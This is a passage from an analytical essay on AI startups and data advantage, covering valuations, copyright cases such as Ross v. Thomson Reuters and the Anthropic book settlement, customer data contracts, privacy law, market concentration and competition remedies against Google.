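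Private investors were meanwhile paying more for startups in the same fields. Harvey's valuation rose from $11 billion in March to about $15.5 billion in September, and OpenEvidence's rose from $12 billion in January to $15 billion in September. OpenEvidence's September valuation was still below what it had sought earlier, since PYMNTS's *Medical AI Startup OpenEvidence Weighs $200 Million Funding Round* (2026) reported in July that the company was considering a round at $20 billion.

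These valuations depend mostly on growth. Harvey's investors valued it at about 39 times its annual revenue. To earn them 20% a year for five years, the company must grow to be worth about $39 billion. If such companies then sell for ten times revenue, Harvey will need revenue of $3.9 billion, nearly ten times what it has now. Its investors clearly expect it to win many customers, but the valuation is weak evidence of whether it could keep them for twenty years. A few buyers also set the price in a private round, and sceptics cannot easily bet against it. If Harvey lists its shares, its filings may show how many customers renew, which would be better evidence.

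### The trouble with studying winners

All of these companies except Chegg were chosen because they became valuable, which makes their data look more important than it may have been. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 startups have exclusive data and that 5% of startups succeed whether they have it or not. Five successes will have exclusive data and 45 won't. An author could write convincing case studies that credit those five successes to data, even though it made no difference, and could probably credit the same successes to brilliant salespeople.

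Failed companies leave fewer records than successful ones. Casado and Lauten don't name the two incumbents that lost to a startup with synthetic data. A startup that spent three years licensing veterinary records and then closed would probably never appear in an investor's essay, whether its data was worthless or it ran out of money. Most accounts of successes come from the companies themselves, their investors, or journalists who interviewed them just after they raised money.

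Andrusko and Rampell's six fields could provide a fairer test, because they published the list before anyone knew which startups would succeed. A researcher could record which startups are now collecting data in those fields, which of them have exclusive contracts, and which similar startups have none, then count how many in each group are still in business in 2031.

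## Court rulings, contracts and control of data

A startup that collects records in one of Andrusko and Rampell's six fields also needs some way to stop rivals from collecting the same records. Holding a copy of a town hall's building permits, for instance, gives it no right to stop a rival from getting another. Companies control data by several legal and technical means, all of which have gaps:

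| Source of control | What it protects | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret law | Information that is valuable because its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret | Rivals who work out the same thing independently |
| Contract | Whatever the parties agree on, including plain facts | Anyone who never agreed to it |
| Copyright | Original wording, images and arrangement | Facts, ideas and fair use |
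| EU database right | A substantial investment in gathering, checking or presenting data | Investment in creating the data; the US has no such right |
| Privacy law | The people whom the records describe | Data that no longer identifies anyone |
| Technical limits | Anything behind a login, a query limit or encryption | Whatever customers can see or export |

### The weak protection of facts

In 1991 the US Supreme Court ruled that Rural, a telephone company, couldn't use copyright to stop a publisher called Feist from copying listings out of its directory. Rural had collected the names and numbers, but work alone doesn't make facts copyrightable, and listing names alphabetically isn't creative. Sensor readings, prices, delivery times and test results are also facts, so a startup can't copyright them, however much it paid to collect them.

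European law gives more protection. Since 1996, a company that invests substantially in a database has had the right to stop others from extracting large parts of it for 15 years. But in 2004 the EU's highest court held that money spent creating the data doesn't count toward that investment. British horse racing's governing body therefore couldn't use this right to stop a bookmaker from using lists of runners that the body had drawn up. A startup may have the same problem with logs its product generates.

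Trade-secret law covers facts, but a startup reveals some of its data whenever its product answers a question. A bot run by a competitor of Compulife, which sells life-insurance quotes, collected more than 43 million quotes from a public website. In 2020 a US appeals court held that taking so many could be theft of a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote for free. The ruling may help a startup whose rival distils its product by asking millions of questions, but it doesn't help much against a rival who asks a few thousand as an ordinary customer, unless the startup's contract forbids it.

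Contracts can protect data more effectively than better-known areas of law. The startup hiQ used public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were likely to quit. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017, and an appeals court twice held that scraping public pages probably didn't violate the federal law against hacking. But in 2022 a judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, failed in 2024 because a judge held that Meta's terms didn't cover scraping public pages without logging in. A company that wants its contract to bind scrapers should therefore put its data behind a login.

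### What Ross took from Westlaw

The startup Ross Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), Ross had about ten million court opinions to train it on, which nobody can copyright, but lacked examples of which passages answered which legal questions.

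A contractor, LegalEase, wrote about 25,000 memos to supply those examples. Each had a question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. To save time, the drafters based questions on thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are its editors' short summaries of the points of law in an opinion. The "great" passages were most often those Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. Ross could get the raw text of the opinions free, but it took Westlaw's expert judgment about which text mattered.

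Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. It argued that it had refused Ross a licence and that Ross could have used the public court opinions alone, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. Judge Stephanos Bibas largely left the matter for a jury in 2023, but changed his mind in February 2025. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* explains that he became the first US judge to decide whether training AI on copyrighted works is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission.

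Judges weigh four factors in deciding fair use: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. Bibas thought the second and third favoured Ross, but he gave more weight to the other two because Ross had copied for profit and meant to compete with Westlaw. He found that Ross had infringed 2,243 of the 21,787 headnotes in dispute and left the rest for trial, the ABA Journal reported. For each of those 2,243, the memo's question was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the wording of the court opinion, that no reasonable juror could have doubted the copying.

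The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling on September 29, 2026. Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to customers. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the judges called this use "minimally transformative at best" because the training served a product that did much the same job as Westlaw. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court After Appeals Court Refuses* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the court refused to rehear the case on December 2 and that Ross's lawyers plan to ask the Supreme Court to take it.

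Ross had closed in early 2021. A lawsuit can therefore protect an incumbent's data long before a court decides the case, because the startup has to pay lawyers and persuade investors to fund it in the meantime.

### How far the Ross ruling reaches

The weakest part of the ruling may be its treatment of the headnotes as original. Under the merger doctrine, copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges got this doctrine wrong. Westlaw tells its editors in its guidelines to generally follow the court's language, which supports the criticism. The judges reasoned that editors still have to choose which point to summarise, which facts to include and how to make the summary stand on its own.

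Five months earlier, the same court had ruled for UpCodes, which runs a searchable database of building codes and had republished copyrighted technical standards that governments had written into law. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains that the court found this likely to be fair use because UpCodes was telling people "only what the law is". A startup in the Third Circuit's territory is therefore much safer copying the law than copying a competitor's notes on it.

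Lawyers disagree about what Ross's defeat means for chatbots. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thinks the reasoning will hurt chatbot developers (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). But the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross's product only found existing passages, and it competed more directly with the owner of the copied material than a chatbot competes with most authors, as Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* before the appeal was argued. Application startups have more reason to worry than chatbot developers, because many want to replace an established product in one field, and that product's labels are the most convenient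 training data.

Thomson Reuters can keep its headnotes from competitors, but a competitor can pay for a substitute. If writing each memo's question from the publicly available court opinion had taken a drafter 15 extra minutes at $100 an hour, Ross would have paid $625,000 more for its 25,000 memos. Today a language model could draft the questions and a lawyer could check a sample.

### Buying, scanning and pirating books

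A group of authors sued Anthropic over books it had used to train Claude. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train on books they have lawfully bought, but that this did not extend to piracy (JURIST, *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic settled that summer.

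*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), issued on July 20 by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, approves a settlement in which Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works. That is about $3,000 per work before legal fees, or four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. The settlement covers only books whose owners had registered the copyright in time. Spread over every pirated copy Anthropic downloaded, the payment comes to about $214 per copy. Several people have appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

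The $3,000 isn't a licence fee. Authors gave up claims about past copying and training, but kept any claims about what Claude writes and about Anthropic's conduct from August 25, 2025 onwards. Still, the figure gives startups a rough idea of what piracy could cost. Suppose a startup wants to train on 10,000 books, and that buying a used copy and scanning it costs $20:

| Route | Cost per book | Cost of 10,000 books |
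|---|---|---|
| Buy and scan | $20 (assumed) | $200,000 |
| Pirate, then pay the usual statutory minimum | $750 | $7.5 million |
| Pirate, then settle at Anthropic's rate | $3,000 | $30 million |
| License at HarperCollins's reported price | $5,000 | $50 million |
| Pirate, then pay the statutory maximum | $150,000 | $1.5 billion |

If other courts follow Alsup, a startup and its rivals can all get published books cheaply, so owning them gives nobody an advantage. The startup may still need a licence to show long passages to its users, because Alsup's ruling concerned training. That is one reason a retrieval product such as OpenEvidence pays publishers. A startup also can't buy and scan an archive that is available only by subscription. A Westlaw subscriber never owns a copy, and the subscription agreement can forbid training. Publishers that want to charge for training therefore have a reason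 to sell access rather than copies.

Judges disagree about whether authors lose anything when a developer trains on their work without paying. Bibas held that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough to count against Ross, according to Ballard Spahr (2025). Alsup held that copyright doesn't entitle authors to that market. Judge Vince Chhabria, who ruled for Meta in a similar case two days later, called the argument about lost licence fees circular, since authors would lose those fees only if developers needed a licence. He thought authors had a better argument, that a flood of machine-written books could reduce sales of their own, but those suing Meta had barely made it. The price of published data depends heavily on which view prevails. If developers don't need permission, publishers can charge only for convenience, such as clean files and prompt updates.

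### What a customer contract has to settle

Few application startups will train mainly on published books. Most want their customers' records, and their rights to those come from contracts.

The customer usually keeps ownership of its documents and lets the vendor use them to provide the service. Data created inside the product is harder to classify. When a lawyer corrects a clause that a model drafted, the correction could be the client's work product, feedback on the software, or both. Vendors often claim broad rights to feedback, so a contract's definition of "feedback" may matter more than its ownership clause. Impink and colleagues draw on an economic theory in which the owner of an asset keeps every right that a contract doesn't assign. If that applies here, a startup whose contract doesn't mention reusing the customer's records has to ask for that right. Some startups give clients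 shares in exchange for access to the clients' data.

A customer may also be unable to give permission because it owes confidentiality to others, as a law firm does to its clients. In the United States, a hospital's software supplier generally needs the hospital's permission even to remove names from patient records for the supplier's own use.

The contract should specify whether the vendor can train a shared model on several customers' pooled records. Customers have objected when they thought a vendor was doing this without asking. In August 2023 Zoom promised not to train AI models on customers' calls and chats, after users noticed that its new terms seemed to allow it. In May 2024 Slack's customers discovered that Slack used their data by default to train models for features such as search ranking, and that they had to send an email to opt out. Slack said it didn't use the data to train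 generative models. In August 2025 the transcription company Otter.ai was sued for allegedly recording people without their consent and training on what they said.

Frawley (2026), in *AI vendors are relearning the oldest rule in the data business*, warns customers that their data could soon be improving their competitors' tools. The warning is accurate for across-user learning when a vendor's customers compete with each other. Across-user learning makes a startup attractive to investors, but it can therefore deter the customers whose data the startup needs.

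When a contract ends, the vendor can delete a customer's files, but their influence remains in any shared model trained on them. A startup can avoid this problem by keeping each customer's fine-tuning in a separate file, but then other customers don't benefit from it. If the contract only requires the vendor to delete "customer data", the parties may later disagree about whether that includes the model. A vendor that trained without permission can be forced to delete its model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo-app company Everalbum delete face-recognition algorithms it had built from users' pictures.

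The startup also has to make promises about how its foundation-model supplier handles data. OpenAI said in March 2023 that it would stop training on data sent through its API unless customers opted in, though it would keep the data for 30 days to check for abuse. But in May 2025 a judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including those of many business users, and the order stayed in force until September. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. A startup that uses a supplier's model to label its records should check whether it may train its own model on those labels.

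### What a ban on pooling costs

Suppose a contract-review startup has 40 clients, each with 2,500 corrected clauses, and that its error falls with more data at the rate Hestness and colleagues measured for speech recognition (an exponent of 0.3). The benefit of pooling depends on how many clients agree to it:

| Clients that allow pooling | Clauses the model can learn from | Removable error compared with full pooling |
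|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100,000 | The same |
| 10 | 25,000 | 52% higher |
| None | 2,500 (each client's own) | 202% higher |

A complete ban on combining clients' data leaves a startup with 40 clients holding 40 small datasets instead of one large one, and a forty-first client gets no benefit from the other 40. A rival with no clients could offer that client an equally good model. The ban turns across-user learning into within-user learning, which was far less profitable for the incumbent in Hagiu and Wright's model.

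A startup can benefit from pooling data without every client's consent. If ten of the 40 clients agree, pooling removes about three quarters of the extra error. If each client pays $100,000 a year, a 10% discount for those ten would cost the startup $100,000 a year. The error estimate assumes that clients' corrections are interchangeable. If every law firm wants its own style of indemnity clause, pooling helps less, so a ban on it does less harm.

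A startup can also learn from its clients without pooling their records. An engineer who sees the product miss liability caps for one client can write a better instruction for all clients without copying that client's text. Contracts often treat such general know-how separately from data. Startups may find it easier to get rights to the know-how than to the data, but a rival's engineers can learn the same lessons from their own clients.

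Most AI startups in the survey described earlier seem to lack a clear right to reuse customers' data, so an investor could learn more from a startup's ten largest contracts than from the size of its database.

### Records inside another company's software

Even when customers own their records and want to share them, the maker of the software that stores them may be able to block the transfer. In May 2025 Salesforce changed the terms for Slack, its messaging service, so that outside applications could no longer copy messages in bulk or store them long-term. This hurt Glean, a startup whose product searches all of a company's applications at once. Glean had been indexing its customers' Slack messages, which let it rank them alongside other documents. Under the new terms, it had to query Slack's own search each time and could use only the results Slack returned. Salesforce, which also sells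 AI products, described the change as a safeguard for customers' data.

Epic, whose software stores medical records for many of the largest American hospitals, had a similar dispute with Particle Health, a startup that gathers patients' records for other healthcare companies. In 2024 Epic cut off some of Particle's customers, saying they had requested records for treatment but wanted them for something else. Particle sued, alleging that Epic was protecting a competing product. Both explanations could be true, which makes these cases hard to judge from outside. In September 2025 a judge let part of the case proceed. In March 2025 Celonis, which analyses companies' internal processes, similarly accused the business-software maker SAP of using fees to make it too expensive for customers to share their own data with outsiders.

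Startups in this position have a data advantage only as long as their supplier allows it. They can reduce the risk by collecting some data directly, for instance by having employees work inside the startup's product, or by connecting to several record systems so that no single one is essential. Customers can also insist on export rights when they renew their contracts with the supplier, though a startup's first few customers rarely have the bargaining power to do so. Some governments require companies to give access, and competition authorities have considered the same remedy.

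### Privacy law as a cost and a barrier

Privacy rules burden small firms more because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A startup with $3 million in revenue that spends $300,000 on lawyers, audits and security is spending 10% of its revenue. A company with $3 billion in revenue could spend 30 times as much and use only 0.3%.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, seems to have hurt young companies at first. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared European startups with American ones. The number of venture deals in Europe fell by 17.6% relative to the US, and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. The study covers only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

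The GDPR also favoured large suppliers. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, received visitors' data from more than 27,000 websites. Just after the law took effect, the average website used 15% fewer suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated. Websites mostly dropped small suppliers and kept Google. The number of suppliers per website recovered by the end of 2018.

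A startup that already meets these requirements can benefit from them. Suppose 50,000 patients have agreed to let it train models on their eye scans and later diagnoses. A rival would have to recruit its own patients rather than buy a copy of the data, because these patients agreed to share their records with one company for one purpose. Privacy law can therefore protect lawfully held data better than copyright does, even though lawmakers didn't write it for that purpose.

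Privacy law first protects the people whose data a company holds, and they can change their minds about sharing it. The genetic-testing company 23andMe had DNA data from about 15 million customers, many of whom had also answered questions about their health. Few companies could have matched that collection. When 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, state officials told customers how to delete their data, and about 1.9 million asked the company to delete it within months. A nonprofit led by the company's co-founder bought the business that summer for $305 million, or about $20 for each original customer. The stock market had valued the company at around $6 billion in 2021.

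## Competition inquiries and market concentration

Competition authorities worry that if a company can lawfully keep useful data from its rivals, those rivals won't be able to compete at all. This concern could be justified for only one of foundation models and applications, because their markets differ. A handful of developers sell the leading models, while application startups compete in many separate markets, such as contract review, medical search and coding tools.

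### How concentrated the markets are

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Since 2023, US authorities have treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, down from a previous threshold of 2,500.

Market shares for foundation models are hard to obtain, according to the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026). The published figures disagree largely because they cover different customers. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026) measures use on OpenRouter, where software developers buy access to most companies' models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracks the market for running language models. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports what businesses spend, and *Is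 Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (Abbott and Marar, 2026) gives shares for chatbots.

| Measure | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use on OpenRouter, July 2026 (Akimitsu) | Largest supplier 19% | About 1,150 |
| Running language models, early 2026 (Du) | OpenAI 34% | 2,086 |
| Businesses' spending on language models, 2025 (*The Multi-Lab Enterprise*) | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | At least 2,770 |
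| Chatbots, December 2025 (Abbott and Marar) | ChatGPT 61.3%, Gemini 14.6%, Copilot 12.6% | At least 4,130 |

Each of the last two scores is a minimum because it counts only three suppliers. Du calls a score of 2,086 "moderately concentrated", which was right under the old threshold but not the current one. The spending figures originally came from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and the chatbot figures came from a marketing firm, so neither is authoritative.

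OpenRouter's figures probably understate market concentration. Its customers can change models by editing one line of code, and the figures leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT directly. Measuring market share by tokens instead of revenue can also hide concentration. If ten developers each process a tenth of all tokens, but two charge ten times as much per token as the rest, the HHI is 1,000 by tokens and about 2,650 by revenue.

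Most of the evidence suggests that concentration among model developers has fallen. Du's score was 4,558 in early 2023, when OpenAI had 65% of the market. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports rising concentration even as more companies join the supply chain, but it counts supply relationships between companies, not sales.

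Leading models also lose revenue share quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked individual model versions on OpenRouter and found that a leading version's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period. Other developers' newer versions took about four fifths of the lost share. A version lost 96% of its value in a year, while the capability that a developer carried into its next versions lost roughly 40% to 50%.

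Customers outside OpenRouter seem less willing to switch suppliers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that only 11% of business teams changed suppliers in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already used. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that most firms did most of their work with one model, despite frequent turnover among the leading models.

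There are far fewer figures on market concentration among applications. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Code 54% of the market for coding agents, which alone would put that market's HHI above 2,900. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) finds that a few suppliers dominate the use of models for programming, translation, law and health on OpenRouter. The applications in those fields could still come from many companies, because a hundred legal startups could all rent the same model. Menlo Ventures estimated that startups earned 63% of spending on AI applications in 2025, up from 36% a year earlier, which doesn't suggest that established companies' data was keeping startups out.

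None of these figures shows that data caused the concentration. Computing power is a more obvious bottleneck than data for foundation models. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, Akimitsu reports, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The five largest American technology companies made $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, according to the OECD, with $660 billion forecast for 2026.

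### The case that data entrenches large companies

In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) argues that the largest technology companies gain their advantage by combining several kinds of data. Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate monopolies. Radsch starts with data from the companies' existing services. Google has 15 services with more than 500 million users each, and people upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Google can train its models on that video, but it has told other companies that doing the same would break YouTube's terms. Microsoft owns LinkedIn and GitHub, and Meta has the public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

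These examples show that the companies have a lot of data their rivals lack, but not that the data made their models better. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the two largest shares of business spending in the table, started without a search engine or a social network. Meta had several of the world's largest social services and still fell behind both with business customers.

Large companies can also buy exclusive access to other people's data. Radsch reviewed public information about licensing deals and found that exclusivity was "extraordinarily rare". Reddit, for example, sold access to its users' posts to both Google and OpenAI. Radsch concludes that licensed data is unlikely to be decisive while exclusivity remains rare, but points out that a deal can favour a large buyer without being formally exclusive. For instance, a publisher paid partly in credits for the buyer's cloud service might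 then find it expensive to leave that service. After its deal with Google, Reddit blocked other search engines from indexing its site.

Radsch's best argument is about control over future data. A website that wants visitors from Google has to allow Google's crawler, the program that copies pages for the search index. Google also uses those pages to write the AI answers that appear above its search results. A publisher that refuses this use risks losing its place in the results. Cloudflare, which handles about a fifth of web traffic, has started blocking AI companies' crawlers by default. A new developer may therefore be unable to collect pages that Google can still collect, even though Google hasn't bought exclusive rights to them. Outsiders can't tell how much these pages improve Google's models because they can't compare versions trained with and without them.

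Radsch also mentions legal risk. Google and Microsoft promise to cover business customers' costs if someone sues them for copyright infringement over the output of an AI product. A startup with $5 million in the bank can make the same promise, but a careful customer won't believe it. This advantage comes from money rather than data, but it lets a large company profit from data that a small one might be afraid to use.

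### The case that data is replaceable

Abbott and Marar work at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, and Abbott was previously general counsel of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They object first to calling data a "barrier to entry". Every business has to pay for equipment before it can open, and they regard data as another such cost. In their view, data is a barrier that justifies government action only if that action would make consumers better off.

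They then argue that entrants can get what they need by scraping the web, licensing archives, generating synthetic data or starting from an open-weight model. The right data also matters more than the amount. A face-recognition system for a large American city will work better after training on 100,000 varied faces than on a million faces of one sex or race. Customers can also write software that works with any supplier's model, which makes switching easy.

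Abbott and Marar's main evidence is how quickly rivals caught up with GPT-4. OpenAI had a large lead in September 2023, but by November 2024, 17 laboratories had released models that outperformed the original GPT-4. This is strong evidence that exclusive data didn't prevent others from building a comparable model. It is weaker evidence about competition for customers, because by Abbott and Marar's own figures ChatGPT still had 61.3% of the chatbot market a year later. They attribute part of OpenAI's position to having been first, which is plausible, but it means that a rival can match the product without winning the users.

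The successful newcomers also had help from established competitors. Microsoft invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon invested billions in Anthropic. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, regards such partnerships as an efficient division of labour, in which platforms supply money and computing and developers supply models. That may be right, but entry is difficult if a startup needs $14 billion from an established company. Other startups were held back by the need for money and computing rather than by a lack of data.

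Abbott and Marar's second claim is that early regulation would do more harm than good. They rely heavily on the GDPR's early effects on investment and competition, described earlier. This evidence is relevant to new restrictions on using data, but much less relevant to rules that force a large company to share data, which would let startups get more of it. They argue that companies would collect less data under such rules because rivals could use it free, and that every extra copy would be another target for hackers. The first objection is an open question in the economic models described earlier, and the second is hard to dispute.

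Both sides cite Hagiu and Wright (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy*. Radsch uses it to support the point that a data advantage may correct itself when people use several services or when extra data stops helping. That is less likely when a product combines across-user and within-user learning, as in Hagiu and Wright's earlier work. A consumer chatbot could do both if it remembers each user's past conversations and its developer trains on everyone's. A model that businesses rent usually doesn't, because the contracts often forbid training on their data. The HHI in the table is much higher for chatbots than for use on OpenRouter, which fits this account, but brand recognition and default settings could also explain the difference.

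### Many small monopolies

Exclusive data can also keep a market fragmented. The company with the best archive of Spanish court decisions gains no advantage from it in veterinary medicine or shipping. If each field has its own holder of essential data, many specialised firms can survive, and no company can take over simply by being larger.

The HHI depends on how one defines the market. Suppose one company controls the data in each of 20 fields of equal size. Within each field the HHI is 10,000. Across all 20 it is 20 × 5², or 500, which looks highly competitive even though a law firm that needs Spanish court decisions has only one supplier. Akimitsu cites similar results for the wider American economy, where concentration rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell in local markets.

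Measurements from OpenRouter suggest that different uses of AI behave like different markets. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model version's share of programming work halves in about nine weeks. In role-play, halving takes seven months, and in translation the share doesn't decline. They measured general models, so the differences reflect how much customers in each field gain from a better model, not who holds the data.

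Fragmentation leaves room for startups but also limits how far they can expand. Exclusive records can protect a company in a small field but may be useless in any other. Investors who want a very large company may prefer one with a weaker position in a bigger field.

### When the supplier enters its customers' markets

A foundation-model developer can enter all these fields at once because it already has customers in them. Suppose it enters five of the 20 fields and replaces the existing supplier in each. Its share of the total becomes 25%, and the HHI across all fields rises from 500 to 1,000. If it takes ten fields, the HHI is 2,750. Customers in each field still have only one supplier, but half of all customers now have the same one.

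A supplier whose contracts forbid it to read or train on customers' prompts can still tell which markets to enter, because it knows how much each customer buys. A startup whose bill has grown tenfold in a year has probably found something people want. The supplier can act on that information without the startup's proprietary data, though it may need similar data to make a good product.

Being undercut by its model supplier may be a greater danger to a startup than losing its secrets. Suppose a startup charges $100 a month, pays its supplier $40 for the model and spends $35 on everything else, leaving a profit of $25. Running the model costs the supplier $15, so it also makes $25. If the supplier launches an equally good product at $75, the startup can match that price only by giving up all its profit. The supplier, if it also spends $35 on everything else, still makes $25. It can therefore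 compete for the customer without giving up any profit, unless the startup can switch to a cheaper model from someone else.

The same calculation also gives the supplier a reason not to give its customers worse service, since it earns money from them. *The Inference Bottleneck* formally models this choice for Anthropic, which at the time earned about 80% of its revenue from businesses and developers. In the model, giving those customers worse service than its own chatbot would have cost Anthropic more than it gained. The model predicts a stronger incentive to do so in coding, where Claude Code competes with products such as Cursor, Windsurf and Replit that run on the same models. This prediction rests on assumptions about behaviour, and nobody has measured such a gap in service.

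In at least one open conflict, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to its models in June 2025, with only a few days' notice, while OpenAI was reportedly trying to buy Windsurf. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf kept operating by using other suppliers' models, but it had little protection against losing the model its customers preferred. It regained access after Cognition bought it in July.

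A supplier can also take much of the profit without launching a competing product. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) describes a powerful AI supplier that can charge for each use, which raises its customers' costs, or for access, which reduces the number of companies that can afford to enter. If a government caps one of these fees, the supplier raises the other. This fits the survey of 669 AI startups described earlier, in which established companies still controlled what a growing startup needed. Exclusive data helps a startup negotiate these fees only if the supplier can't serve the same customers without that data.

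### What competition authorities found about data

Authorities have mostly studied these questions through documents, interviews and written submissions. This evidence can establish who holds data and what a contract permits, but not, by itself, how many customers a company would lose if its rivals had the same data. None of the inquiries below estimated that number.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reported in September 2023 that developers had trained most foundation models largely on public data. It was concerned about what would happen if public data ran short and proprietary data became essential. By April 2024 it had turned its attention to partnerships, and had identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. France's competition authority concluded in June 2024 that large digital companies had better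 access to data through their own services, including YouTube, and could outbid smaller developers for other people's content.

The FTC had stronger legal powers for its inquiry, and in January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff reported a year later that the deals gave the cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information about the developers, which is direct evidence that a supplier can learn about a company that depends on it. The staff also said the deals could make it harder for developers to change cloud suppliers. They described the possible harm to competition as a risk and did not find that the companies had broken the law.

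The OECD's *Artificial intelligence, data and competition* (2024) said it was too early to tell how competition would develop, and named access to good data as one possible barrier. The OECD's 2026 brief treats each layer of the industry separately. It lists exclusive data partnerships and feedback loops among the risks in the market for data, and feedback loops among those for foundation models. For applications, it lists network effects, switching costs, default settings and bundling with existing products, and includes data only indirectly, as one of the advantages a company might carry over from another layer. An OECD paper on markets that use AI (2025) says AI may also make entry easier by reducing the size a company needs to be efficient.

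Two authorities have since taken up Radsch's concern about crawlers. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google uses publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI on unfair terms while denying rival developers access to the videos. In January 2026 the CMA proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI answers without leaving its search results. Neither the investigation nor the proposal establishes that anyone has been harmed.

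### Forcing Google to share search data

Courts and governments have taken their strongest action over Google's search data. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, mainly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. In September 2025 he rejected the government's request to force a sale of the Chrome browser, but ordered Google to share some of its data with qualified competitors.

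The order requires Google to provide a snapshot of part of its search index, showing competitors which pages exist and when Google last visited them. Google must also share some of the records of searches and clicks that it uses to train its ranking systems. It doesn't have to share advertising data or the ranking systems themselves. Competitors can also buy Google's search results for a limited period while they build their own. AI companies may qualify, so a chatbot developer could use the data to improve its answers about current events.

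Radsch considers the remedies too narrow because Google keeps all its data and can still use it to improve its AI products. The court considered AI more than this criticism implies, since the order also bans exclusive distribution contracts for Google's Gemini app. But a snapshot of an index goes out of date, so a competitor that receives one still has to pay for its own crawling afterwards.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the judge to suspend the data-sharing requirements during the appeal. The Justice Department filed its own appeal in February. There seems to be no published evidence that any company has entered the search market or grown because of the order. The experiments with Bing described earlier suggest that shared data alone would lead few American users to switch search engines, though an engine much smaller than Bing might benefit more.

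Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Google to offer rival search engines access, on fair terms, to its data on queries, clicks and rankings, with personal data anonymized. Anonymizing the data is difficult because a rare query can identify the person who typed it, for instance if it combines a surname, a village and a disease. Google therefore included only queries that at least 30 signed-in users had entered over 13 months. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, complained that this left out about 99% of distinct queries.

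If that figure is right, the dataset omits most of what a small engine needs, since Cliqz fell behind Google mainly on rare queries. Lowering the threshold would make the data more useful to competitors but less private for users. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google should anonymise the data, what it may charge and whether chatbot developers can have access. The law set a six-month target for a decision.

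### Access to machine data and customer records

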